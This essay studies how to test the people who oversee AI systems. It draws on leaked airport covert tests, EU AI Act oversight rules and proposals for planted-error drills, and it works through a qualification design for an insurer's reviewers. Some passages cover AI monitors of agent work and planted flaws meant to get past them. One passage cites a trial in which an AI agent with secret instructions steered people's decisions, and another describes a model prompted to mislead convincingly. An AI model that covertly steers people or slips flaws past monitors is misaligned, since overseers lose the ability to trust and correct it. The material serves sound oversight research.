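Covert tests are easier to leak than planted images, because inspectors have to walk through an airport full of staff and cameras. Between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff at San Francisco airport followed inspectors on surveillance cameras and on foot, and told checkpoints what the inspectors looked like and where they were, according to DHS OIG's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). Officials from both TSA and the private company that employed the screeners were involved. TSA's managers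 said they had wanted cameras on the inspectors to help them respond quickly to security breaches, after one in February 2003 forced them to evacuate the largest terminal. They denied telling anyone to broadcast descriptions, but the company's staff produced evidence that the order came from a TSA manager.

The descriptions stopped when a control-room employee refused to give them and urged the company's management to intervene. Until January 2005, supervisors still heard whenever a test was starting. This was less useful than a description, but it could let screeners be careful for a day and relax afterwards.

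A warning spread much further in April 2006, after inspectors had begun testing 14 airports. TSA's communications office sent an email headed "Notice of Possible Security Test" to 388 users. It said that the inspectors altered the dates on boarding passes and that one of them, a white woman, carried an ID with a photograph of an Asian woman. A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people still received it, including four at airports yet to be tested. Nobody at TSA told the inspector general about the email, so he had no chance to change the inspectors or their methods.

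TSA objected that airport police had already spread the warning and that its own duty officer had feared the testers were impostors. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) rejected the second explanation because an agency that suspected impostors would be expected to alert the FBI and its own intelligence staff, and TSA had alerted neither. The tests mainly covered access controls run by airlines and airports, so the email is better evidence that warnings spread easily than that TSA screeners' scores were inflated.

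Screeners may also recognise a tester even when nobody has warned them. TSA ran about 6,500 covert tests a year through local staff, about 15 per airport, and officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding people whom the screeners did not know. One small airport used new recruits, National Guard members and FBI employees. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had with local testers. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and concluded that earlier pass rates had probably been too high. TSA told its airport security directors about the contractor's results and kept the contractor on for another six months, during which the gap between the local and contractor results narrowed.

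## What is required and tested of people who oversee AI

American airport screeners have to meet a detection target every month, and airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks. The European Union will soon require employers to choose competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it does not require anyone to test these people. Spain's AI regulator and several groups of researchers have proposed tests, most of which use planted errors.

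### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Article 4 covers AI systems of every kind. It originally required both groups to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, which roughly means knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly and understand its risks. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

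An employer can therefore probably comply by running a course without testing anyone. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* summarises EU guidance on the earlier wording, which recommended that training explain how AI works and warn about risks such as hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). An employer could quiz staff on these topics, but they could have an AI tool answer the questions, as the KPMG partner did.

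Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A good overseer would do all this well, but the provider only has to make it possible, and nobody has to show that a particular overseer can do it.

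Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is the closest the Act comes to a rule about the people who oversee AI. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The article does not define "necessary", and the next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work. The Act does not set a test of their competence either.

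Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They would have begun to cover many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | All AI systems | February 2, 2025 (new wording from July 27, 2026) |
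| Articles 14 and 26 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If a European benefits agency introduced a tool like Nevada's in 2026, and the tool counted as high-risk and kept much the same design, the agency could wait until 2030 to show that its referees were competent to oversee it.

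### Competent at what?

The Act's general wording also obscures the differences between overseers' jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims of oversight. The first is to take over when the AI fails, and the second is to find errors in its output. The third is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone, which requires the person to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones.

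Each aim needs a different test. An examiner could switch the AI off in a simulator to test whether someone can take over, but this would not show whether they notice a wrong statute in a fluent draft. A test containing only wrong drafts would measure how often people catch errors, but not how often they flag correct drafts. Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an employer records its overseers' skills, authority and duties. Filling it in can reveal problems, such as the risk in a hiring example that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. But the template does not include a test of whether the overseers have the skills recorded.

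Technical standards may eventually fill part of this gap. In December 2025, European standards bodies were still drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.

### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors could check compliance. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and been told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. The other is to have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect its errors, step in when they should and replace wrong decisions with right ones.

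A checklist is inexpensive, but an overseer who approves everything can still satisfy every item. It is also unclear how detailed a checklist should be. Items could be added on the overseer's qualifications, for example, or on how long anyone may watch a screen without a break.

Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but specialists must design them and interpret the results. A finding about doctors may not apply to loan officers, and it is unclear whether an employer should repeat an experiment after every software update or change of staff. Examiners sometimes cannot agree on the right answers. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so a hiring recommendation that is an error under one definition may be correct under another.

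Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a clear result can still be wrong. If all 40 of an agency's referees have taken the course and have a stop button, the auditor has no reason to look further. Testing a random sample of overseers regardless of the checklist result would avoid this.

The cost argument is also weaker for a competency check than for research. Comparing screen designs to see which best supports overseers takes one or more controlled experiments. To check whether a referee catches wrong drafts, an agency needs only drafts with known faults and someone to count the results. But Langer and colleagues are right that the lack of a testable standard also creates problems. Small firms cannot tell whether they comply, and almost any arrangement can pass because its owner can justify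 it afterwards.

### Knowing about the bias

Telling people about automation bias does not seem to protect them from it, which would limit the value of a checklist. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people using an imperfect aid follow its wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag. Experts do this too, and training or instructions had not prevented it. The review predates today's AI systems, which can also write a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, but wrong AI recommendations also made people slightly less accurate in the default-judgment experiment of 2026.

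An overseer could explain automation bias correctly in a written test and still approve a wrong draft at work. To test whether overseers catch errors, an examiner has to show them wrong output.

### Forced errors in Spain

A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), recommends something close to this. It suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how staff respond. Deployers would use it before launching a system and again as a training exercise.

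One of the guide's examples is a smart insulin pump whose doses a doctor has to approve. In forced-error mode, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In another example, the system suggests a range of financial aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and an official has to correct it.

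Asking the doctor for the correct dose makes the exercise harder to game, because a doctor who rejects every dose still has to supply the right ones. The deployer should also count how often the doctor replaces a sound dose with a worse one.

AESIA limits the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This protects patients, but it also means the doctors know they are being tested, as breast-screening readers do. A doctor who examines every dose closely during an hour-long test may be less careful at the end of a long shift.

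The guide also recommends that training end with an evaluation, and that deployers pay particular attention to training and evaluation when a new version of the system arrives. But it does not specify how many errors to plant, how many a doctor must catch or how often to repeat the exercise. Its list of 32 suggested documents includes a manual for the forced-error mode but no record of anyone's results. An auditor working from that list could confirm that the test exists but not whether the doctors passed.

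### Reliance drills

A reliance drill can take place without warning during ordinary work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff to see who clicks. Its main example is a doctor who uses an AI system to draft replies to patients' emails and can either edit a draft or send it unchanged.

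The investigators first choose an error to plant, one serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would see it. Doctors normally give reliable advice, so any mistake that could harm a patient makes the AI's draft worse than what the doctor would have written. In jobs where speed counts as well as accuracy, it is harder to say which errors make the AI's help worse than none, so investigators may have to plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones people miss.

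In the proposed drill, the AI would put a small medical inaccuracy into perhaps one in a thousand draft replies to patients. If a doctor tried to send one of these drafts, the system would flag the doctor as possibly over-reliant on AI. Several factors would reduce the risk to patients. Most emails to them are not urgent, the email system can stop a faulty reply from going out, and doctors could have the option to suspend drills when a patient needs a quick answer.

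Afterwards, the investigators check that the drill has harmed nobody and explain it to the doctor. A first failure leads only to a warning. A doctor who keeps failing might take a course on techniques such as checklists. If many doctors fail, the hospital should consider changing how they work with the AI or, in an extreme case, removing it.

Investigators can write the errors by hand or instruct the AI to produce them. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, an exam question about a breathless woman with an unusual heart sound. The right answer was a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. They told the model to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, and it answered that the cause was a narrowed valve and gave a plausible reason. This method makes errors easy to produce, but errors written to persuade may be harder to spot than the model's ordinary mistakes,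 or may have a recognisable style.

One planted error per thousand drafts also gives very little data for judging an individual. Suppose a doctor reviews 50 drafts a day on 220 days a year, and so sees 11 planted errors a year. A doctor who catches nine in ten would miss at least one in about two years out of three, and the system would flag the doctor. The doctor would need more than eleven years to see 125 planted errors, the number of planted images that gave a moderately reliable score for screeners at one European airport. A hospital could still pool the results of 100 doctors to find out how often wrong drafts get through.

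A failed drill is also hard to interpret. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem one would solve better alone. But a doctor may approve a wrong dose because they don't know the right one, and would have made the same mistake without the AI. That doctor needs to learn about the drug, and a warning to trust the AI less would not help. The hospital could distinguish over-reliance from lack of knowledge by giving doctors similar questions without AI.

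### Objections to drills

The most serious objection is that someone may act on a planted error. Hunter and colleagues reply that investigators should run live drills only where they are confident of stopping the error in time. They would never allow live drills in the command of nuclear weapons, for example, and would use a separate training environment there. In a hospital, a manager could secretly time the drills to avoid emergencies.

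This reply works well for email, because software can hold a message back, but less well for a diagnosis that the doctor reads on a screen and passes on aloud to a nurse. Even if a manager schedules a drill for a quiet hour, an emergency may begin during it.

Staff who expect a drill at any moment may also become anxious or stop trusting the AI when it is right. Hunter and colleagues propose monitoring morale and explaining after each drill that AI systems make mistakes but can also detect illnesses that a doctor would have missed. They acknowledge that the drill does not measure excessive distrust, so a hospital would also need to count false alarms.

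Staff may also learn to spot the drills. One suggested safeguard stops doctors from sending any emails during a drill, but they would soon realise that blocked email meant a planted error. The hospital should instead let doctors press "send" as usual and hold back only the faulty message. It should also give each doctor different errors, so that a colleague's tip is of little use.

Some staff may avoid the drills by using AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Hunter and colleagues would explain to them that such tools may be unreliable or insecure. This is their least convincing reply, because some of KPMG Australia's staff used AI in tests after the firm had run a campaign to explain the rules.

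Hunter and colleagues report no trials of reliance drills, but they outline one. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. A third would work alone, a third would get AI advice, and a third would get the same advice plus one or two unscored questions with deliberately wrong advice. Students in the last group would learn straight away whether they had noticed the wrong advice. If drills work, they should follow less bad advice on the remaining questions, though their total score might fall if they also started to reject good advice.

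The trial would be cheap, and it could show whether one or two drills make people more careful for the rest of an hour. A hospital would also want to know whether the effect lasts for months and whether it extends to errors unlike those in the drill. The experiments with planted Ts and Os suggest that it may not extend to such errors.

### Planted flaws at AI companies

AI developers have a similar problem with their own staff. AI agents now do much of the companies' research and programming, other AI systems monitor the agents, and people review a small selection of what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers plant flaws in this work and report the results to the American government.

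They suggest two measures. One is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. For the other, a company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents about major decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model, and count how many of those proposals people overruled.

Besides airport screening, Pistillo and colleagues cite American clinical laboratories as a precedent. These laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. Outside testers have planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate its human review extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

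The combined measure would reveal little about the reviewers, because so little of the agents' work reaches them. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of these. A flaw planted at random would almost never reach a reviewer, so the result would depend mainly on the monitors and on how the company selects cases for review. To test the reviewers, the company would have to plant flaws among the 50. At five a week, collecting 100 results would take 20 weeks, and these would be spread over the whole team.

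The measure for major decisions is closer to a competency check. A recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite gives some reason to worry about such decisions. In 86% of cases, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway. A company that used this measure should also report how many sound proposals its managers overruled.

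Pistillo and colleagues add in a footnote that such tests probably overstate how well people detect flaws in real life, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A regulator can therefore learn more from a bad result than from a good one, since reviewers who miss half the planted flaws when they suspect a test are unlikely to do better in their ordinary work.

### Measuring the person apart from the tool

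Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, explain how an organisation could distinguish a reviewer's own skill from the help an AI checker provides. It would test the same people with and without the checker, on new cases for which independent experts have determined the right answers, and calculate d′, a measure of skill that accounts for false alarms.

In their example, people who wrongly flag 5% of sound cases catch 50.0% of errors without the checker (a d′ of about 1.64) and 91.1% with it (about 2.99). An employer that tested its staff only with the checker would see the 91.1% and might conclude that they could manage without it.

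The organisation would also test the checker alone. In the model, the squares of the d′ values add up if the person and the checker contribute separate evidence and the person makes full use of both:

d′(person with checker)² = d′(person alone)² + d′(checker alone)²

The checker in the example has a d′ of 2.5, and 1.64² + 2.5² is about 2.99². Someone who copied its verdicts would also have a d′ of 2.5 and would catch about 80% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. A result well below 91% would suggest that people are deferring to the checker, or that they and the checker tend to miss the same errors. The formula assumes the checker gives a graded score. If it only passes or fails each case, people have less evidence to combine with their own, and some of the shortfall is not their fault.

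Such tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the estimate of d′ in this example has a standard error of about 0.25, so at a false-alarm rate of 5%, people who actually catch half of the errors could appear to catch from about 31% to 69%. Using 400 sound cases narrows the range to about 38% to 62%. Adding sound cases is usually easier than adding faulty ones, but few employers could ask each overseer to review 500 cases.

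Even a larger test measures only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Gan and Gan recommend that an organisation first name the kinds of error its staff must catch and then plant those. The organisation can then make an honest claim that an auditor can check, such as "our referees catch 90% of wrong citations". They suggest planting errors where natural ones are too rare. Otherwise, an examiner can use the AI's real mistakes, which may include kinds that nobody would have invented. But someone has to find those mistakes first, so the test still leaves out errors that everyone has missed.

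### Skill that fades after the test

Passing one test does not show that an overseer will still have the skill a year later. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. At several centres, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall, but it is consistent with doctors losing the habit of searching for themselves.

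Gan and Gan also modelled why an employer might let this happen. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak automated checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works, and its staff catch 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a much better checker, the organisation catches 99.3% while the checker works, but practice is no longer worth its cost, and staff catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. Retraining closes most of the gap after ten simulated periods. The figures depend on invented costs and rates of forgetting, but they illustrate Bainbridge's point that the best automation may need the most spending on training.

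American nuclear regulators require reactor operators to keep practising and to pass regular tests. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume, and every operator must pass an operating test each year. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the tool, take regular tests without it, and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The minimum would depend on how many errors a reviewer must be able to catch, because hours of practice do not prove that someone can still find a mistake.

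## A worked design for an AI overseer's qualification

This design is for an invented insurer whose AI system reads claims and drafts decisions, each with an amount to pay or a reason for refusal. Forty reviewers each approve, correct or send back 100 drafts a day, which leaves four and a half minutes per draft in a 7.5-hour day. About 2% of the drafts are wrong, so each reviewer sees about 440 wrong drafts in a year of 220 working days. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets 44 through, while one who catches 60% lets 176 through. The insurer wants a qualification that distinguishes these two reviewers and is hard to game. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has tried out the whole design.

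### The errors to catch

The insurer starts by listing the errors its reviewers must catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on AI reviewers, planted wrong figures in drafts about companies, such as figures from an out-of-date period, figures from another company and figures with swapped digits. An insurance draft can likewise state the wrong amount, quote last year's policy, apply an exclusion that isn't in the customer's policy, or cite a letter that doesn't exist.

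A reviewer can find all of these by checking the draft against the claim file. Omissions are harder to find, such as when a draft refuses a claim without mentioning the engineer's report that supports it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that nothing in a draft shows what is missing, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. Candidates therefore need the whole claim file during the test.

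A candidate who secretly copies an AI checker's verdicts may also lose marks on omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI systems that check clinical notes are particularly bad at noticing omissions, and that five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. Newer systems may do better.

Reviewers need time as much as knowledge. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one figure per draft, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. It missed errors only in lines it had not checked. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but *Counting the Bandages* allots three minutes to each lookup, and at that speed the insurer's reviewers have time for one per draft. If most reviewers fail the test, the insurer should first check whether 100 drafts a day is too many.

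### Three checks

Once a year, reviewers take a supervised test in which they review 100 new drafts in one working day, which is the normal pace. Twenty of the drafts are wrong. On another morning, they spend an hour answering 60 questions about policy rules without AI. Their answers help the insurer distinguish over-reliance on the AI from ignorance of the rules.

About twice a year, without notice, a reviewer's queue fills with closed claims disconnected from the payment system. Partway through, the AI starts to make the same mistake in every flood claim, as it might after a faulty update. The reviewer should notice the pattern, stop approving flood claims and report the problem. The AI then goes offline and the reviewer decides ten claims by hand. Examiners grade this first attempt, which the reviewer makes without any briefing or practice, as airlines do in a first look. Every reviewer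 faces both problems, but the type of claim, the mistake and the timing vary.

If everyone had exactly two simulations a year, a reviewer who had just finished the second could relax until January. The insurer could instead give each reviewer a 1 in 110 chance of a simulation every working day. That averages two a year, but about 13% of reviewers would have none in a given year.

The third check consists of planted errors in ordinary work, a form of reliance drill.

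| Check | Gaming it makes harder | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised test on new drafts | Memorising old cases; letting a colleague or chatbot answer | Practising only the listed kinds of error; being careful for one day |
| Unannounced simulation | Rehearsing for a known date and scenario | Hearing about the scenario from colleagues who have faced it |
| Planted errors in live work | Being careful only when an examiner is present | Recognising the plants; flagging more drafts; using a private chatbot |

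### Length and pass mark

The insurer could save money by planting only ten errors in the supervised test. The table shows how often reviewers of different ability would pass tests of three lengths, each with a pass mark of 80%. These rates hold if all errors are equally hard to catch and catching one does not affect the chance of catching another.

| Pass mark | Reviewer who catches 60% | Reviewer who catches 75% | Reviewer who catches 90% |
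|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 errors | 17% | 53% | 93% |
| 16 of 20 errors | 5% | 41% | 96% |
| 32 of 40 errors | 0.6% | 30% | 98% |

Increasing the number of errors in the test from 10 to 20 removes most of the weak reviewer's chance of passing by luck. Increasing it to 40 helps less and would require either a second day or errors in 40 of the 100 drafts, which would be even less like normal work. The insurer therefore chooses 20. No test of practical length gives a reliable result for a reviewer who catches 75% of errors, so examiners should not treat a score of 15 or 16 as a precise measurement.

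If the test has four errors of each of the five kinds, a reviewer who misses every omission but catches everything else scores 16 out of 20 and passes. The insurer therefore also requires reviewers to catch at least two of the four errors of each kind. A reviewer with a 90% chance of catching each error would fail this requirement less than 2% of the time.

The insurer should try the test on its reviewers before relying on it, because they may be unable to reach the 80% pass mark. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. Hardly anyone with that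 detection rate would pass. If the insurer's reviewers did as badly, it would have to give them more time or better tools, because lowering the pass mark would only hide the problem.

### A limit on false alarms

The test's other 80 drafts are sound, and a reviewer may wrongly flag no more than eight. Suppose someone who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound drafts starts flagging more readily, until they catch 80% of errors. If their d′ stays the same, they will wrongly flag about 15% of sound drafts. Their chance of catching at least 16 errors rises from 5% to 63%, but they will usually flag more than eight sound drafts, so their chance of meeting both requirements is about 10%. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound drafts meets both about 94% of the time.

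Reviewers must also say what is wrong with a draft and give the correct decision, as in the Spanish regulator's insulin pump example. A flag with no reason, or the wrong reason, does not count as a catch.

### Retakes

Allowing three attempts at the ten-error test would raise the weak reviewer's chance of passing at least once from 17% to 42%. With 20 errors, the chance would rise from 5% to about 15%. Every attempt must use new drafts, because memorising old ones would raise these figures further.

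But allowing only one attempt would be unfair. If all forty reviewers caught 90% of errors, one or two would still fail each year through bad luck. The insurer could allow one retake and require either a pass on the new test alone or at least 32 of the 40 errors across both tests. The combined mark would be stricter. It would keep the weak reviewer's overall chance of passing near 5%, compared with 10% if the retake counted alone, and would raise the good reviewer's to 99%.

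The combined mark is unfair to someone who has learned from the first failure, since their old mistakes still count. The insurer could use the combined mark when the retake comes within days, and count only the new test when the reviewer has had proper training in between. In either case, someone else should check the reviewer's decisions until the reviewer passes.

### Planting errors in live work

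At one planted error per 200 drafts, each reviewer sees one every two working days, or 20 in 40 working days. If the insurer applied the 16-of-20 rule to every batch of 20, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would have about a one in five chance of failing at least once a year. A poor batch should therefore lead only to a closer look, such as an early supervised test. Each reviewer sees 110 planted errors a year, close to the 125 that gave moderately reliable scores for screeners at one European airport.

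The team's results become useful much sooner. The forty reviewers together see 20 plants a day, so within two weeks the insurer has 200 results and can estimate the team's detection rate to within about five percentage points.

A forensic laboratory in Texas has shown that an employer can plant test cases in demanding work without most staff noticing. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center mixed invented cases with its real ones. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. The laboratory copied the packaging, wording and case numbers that police officers used, and it had real officers make the requests when analysts could see who had requested a test.

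The disguise matters because announced tests do not resemble routine casework and may inflate accuracy, as *Blind testing in firearms* explains. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on announced ones.

The insurer also needs to disguise its planted errors. It should copy the AI's own past mistakes where it can, so that the errors do not stand out as some digitally inserted weapons do in X-ray images. For every invented claim with a faulty draft, it should also plant one with a sound draft. Otherwise, a reviewer who noticed that a customer did not exist would know that the draft was wrong.

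### Removing the plants

The insurer plants errors only in drafts for invented claims, so that no real customer is waiting for the decision. It builds these claims from closed ones, changing the names and details. The reviewer can press "approve" on these drafts as usual, but the software blocks the payment and the letter.

Invented claims can still cause trouble outside the test. The Houston laboratory had to keep its fake evidence out of real criminal databases. It entered volunteers' fingerprints under false names in a local database only. It also limited the invented crimes to property and other non-violent offences, because it sent prints from more serious cases to state and federal databases. It checked DNA results against an internal list of staff and purchased samples before any could reach the national database.

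An insurer would have to keep invented claims out of its accounts, its fraud records and any database it shares with other insurers. If it trains the AI on decisions that reviewers have approved, it must also remove the invented claims from that data, or the AI will learn from them. Someone should check every evening that the number of invented claims removed equals the number inserted, and stop inserting them if it does not.

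### Signs of gaming in the results

Response times can show that a candidate has seen a question before. In one experiment, 93 undergraduates took a maths test of 25 questions, and some had studied 12 of the questions for 20 minutes beforehand. Those who had also studied the answers spent 20 seconds on each of the 12, compared with 77 seconds for students who had seen nothing. On the unfamiliar questions, they took slightly longer than the other students. A fast answer can also be a guess, so the researchers compared each time with the times of unprepared students who had got the same question right or wrong. This method correctly sorted 68 of 70 students by whether they had seen questions beforehand.

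That accuracy would be hard to match in a workplace. Two thirds of the students had seen nearly half the test, and the researchers had a comparison group they knew was honest. In place of that group, an insurer could use answer times from a trial of the questions. A candidate who knows that answers are timed can also wait before answering.

An employer learns more from the pattern of a reviewer's live work over months than from a single fast approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. Either could mean that the reviewer is paying less attention or has become more efficient, and planted errors can help distinguish the two.

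Similar answers are another sign that candidates may have shared answers. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared right answers, because two candidates who know the subject will get many of the same questions right. If two reviewers working independently each miss four of 20 equally hard errors, the chance that they miss the same four is 1 in 4,845. In practice the chance is higher, because some errors are harder to find and honest reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Written reasons are better evidence, because two people seldom invent the same wrong explanation. However, two people who used the same chatbot might give the same explanation without having spoken to each other.

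### Reused questions and new ones

Writing new questions is expensive, so suppose the insurer reuses 40 of the 60 questions on policy rules and writes 20 new ones. A candidate gets 36 of the 40 reused questions right (90%) but only 12 of the 20 new ones (60%). The usual test for a difference between two proportions divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance. Over all 60 questions the candidate got 80% right, so:

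z = (0.90 − 0.60) / √(0.80 × 0.20 × (1/40 + 1/20)) ≈ 2.7

An honest candidate would show a gap this large in favour of the reused questions about 3 times in 1,000. Among 500 honest candidates, one or two would have such a gap by chance, so if the insurer searches everyone's results for large gaps, it should expect to find some innocent people.

The calculation also assumes that the new questions are no harder than the old ones. If honest candidates averaged 90% on the reused questions and 75% on the new ones, roughly 40 to 50 of the 500 would have a gap of at least 30 points. The insurer can compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to people who have seen neither, a step missing from the NASA experiment with student pilots.

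More elaborate methods also make errors. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2016) cites one that detects 80% of people who saw questions in advance and wrongly flags 3% of those who didn't, on a test where 15 of 28 questions had leaked. If 25 of 500 candidates had seen the questions, it would flag 20 of them and about 14 innocent people. If only ten had, most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

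Zimmermann and colleagues looked for leaked questions, which avoids accusing anyone. They took real answers from 920 applicants to German medical schools and simulated a leak of 11 of the 80 questions. When many people have seen a question, it becomes easier than in earlier years and distinguishes less well between strong and weak candidates. People who get one leaked question right also get the others right more often than their ability would explain. Combining these signs, the researchers found all 11 questions when a tenth of the applicants had seen them, but wrongly flagged 5% of the sound questions. They found 10 of the 11 when a twentieth had seen them, and considered the method unreliable for smaller groups. The insurer's forty reviewers are far too few for this method, but several insurers that shared a question bank could use it and drop suspect questions from the scoring.

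Comparing scores across a whole group can give convincing evidence of cheating without identifying who cheated. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analysed an economics course at Brown University whose teacher suspected students of using AI in a take-home exam. The 59 students who finished the course averaged 95.7 out of 100 at home and 48.8 in a supervised final. Harder questions or nerves could lower everyone's marks, but the better students should still have done better in both exams. Topaz and Bahl calculated that explanations without cheating would produce a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.7 between the two sets of scores, but the actual correlation was 0.06.

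They then shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times and found that the real pairs of scores matched no more closely than random pairs. In simulated classes, this test detected a link of about the expected strength 93% of the time, but a weak one only 23% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the two exams did not measure the same ability in the same people. Widespread use of AI would explain that, but so would a final on largely different material. Topaz and Bahl concluded that the scores cannot identify who used AI and do not by themselves justify punishing anyone.

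Twenty-seven other students had dropped the course or skipped the final after the teacher announced that it would be supervised, and about 22 of them reportedly had perfect marks on the take-home exam. An employer that compares supervised and unsupervised scores should therefore make sure everyone takes both tests.

The insurer should treat a suspicious result as a reason to investigate. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data* (2019), which proposes another method for detecting prior knowledge, likewise recommends checking flagged cases against other sources of information. The simplest step is a supervised retest on new questions, which takes an innocent reviewer an hour.

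### How often to repeat the checks

Research on skill decay gives only a rough guide to the interval. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, found that people who stop using a skill lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months. But it covers skills that involve physical movement. Tatel excluded multiple-choice tests of knowledge from the dissertation it is based on, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023). Checking a claim involves almost no physical skill, and the reviewers read claims every day, though they seldom encounter an error.

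Medical skills fade at different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that defibrillation skills decline within four to six months of training, whereas skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts at least a year. How often people use a skill also seems to matter. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* found that knowledge scores differed significantly between reassessments for nurses on general wards but not for nurses in critical care. The study could not track how each nurse's skill changed.

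Knowledge can also improve while performance declines. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, trainees' practical score fell from 16.3 to 14.8 between two refresher courses two months apart, while their knowledge score rose from 16.6 to 17.6. An insurer that repeated only the questions on policy rules could miss a similar decline in practical skill.

The colonoscopy study is closer to the reviewers' job, because the doctors were looking for something easy to miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that their detection rate without AI fell within three months of AI being introduced. However, only 19 doctors took part, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections, including that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

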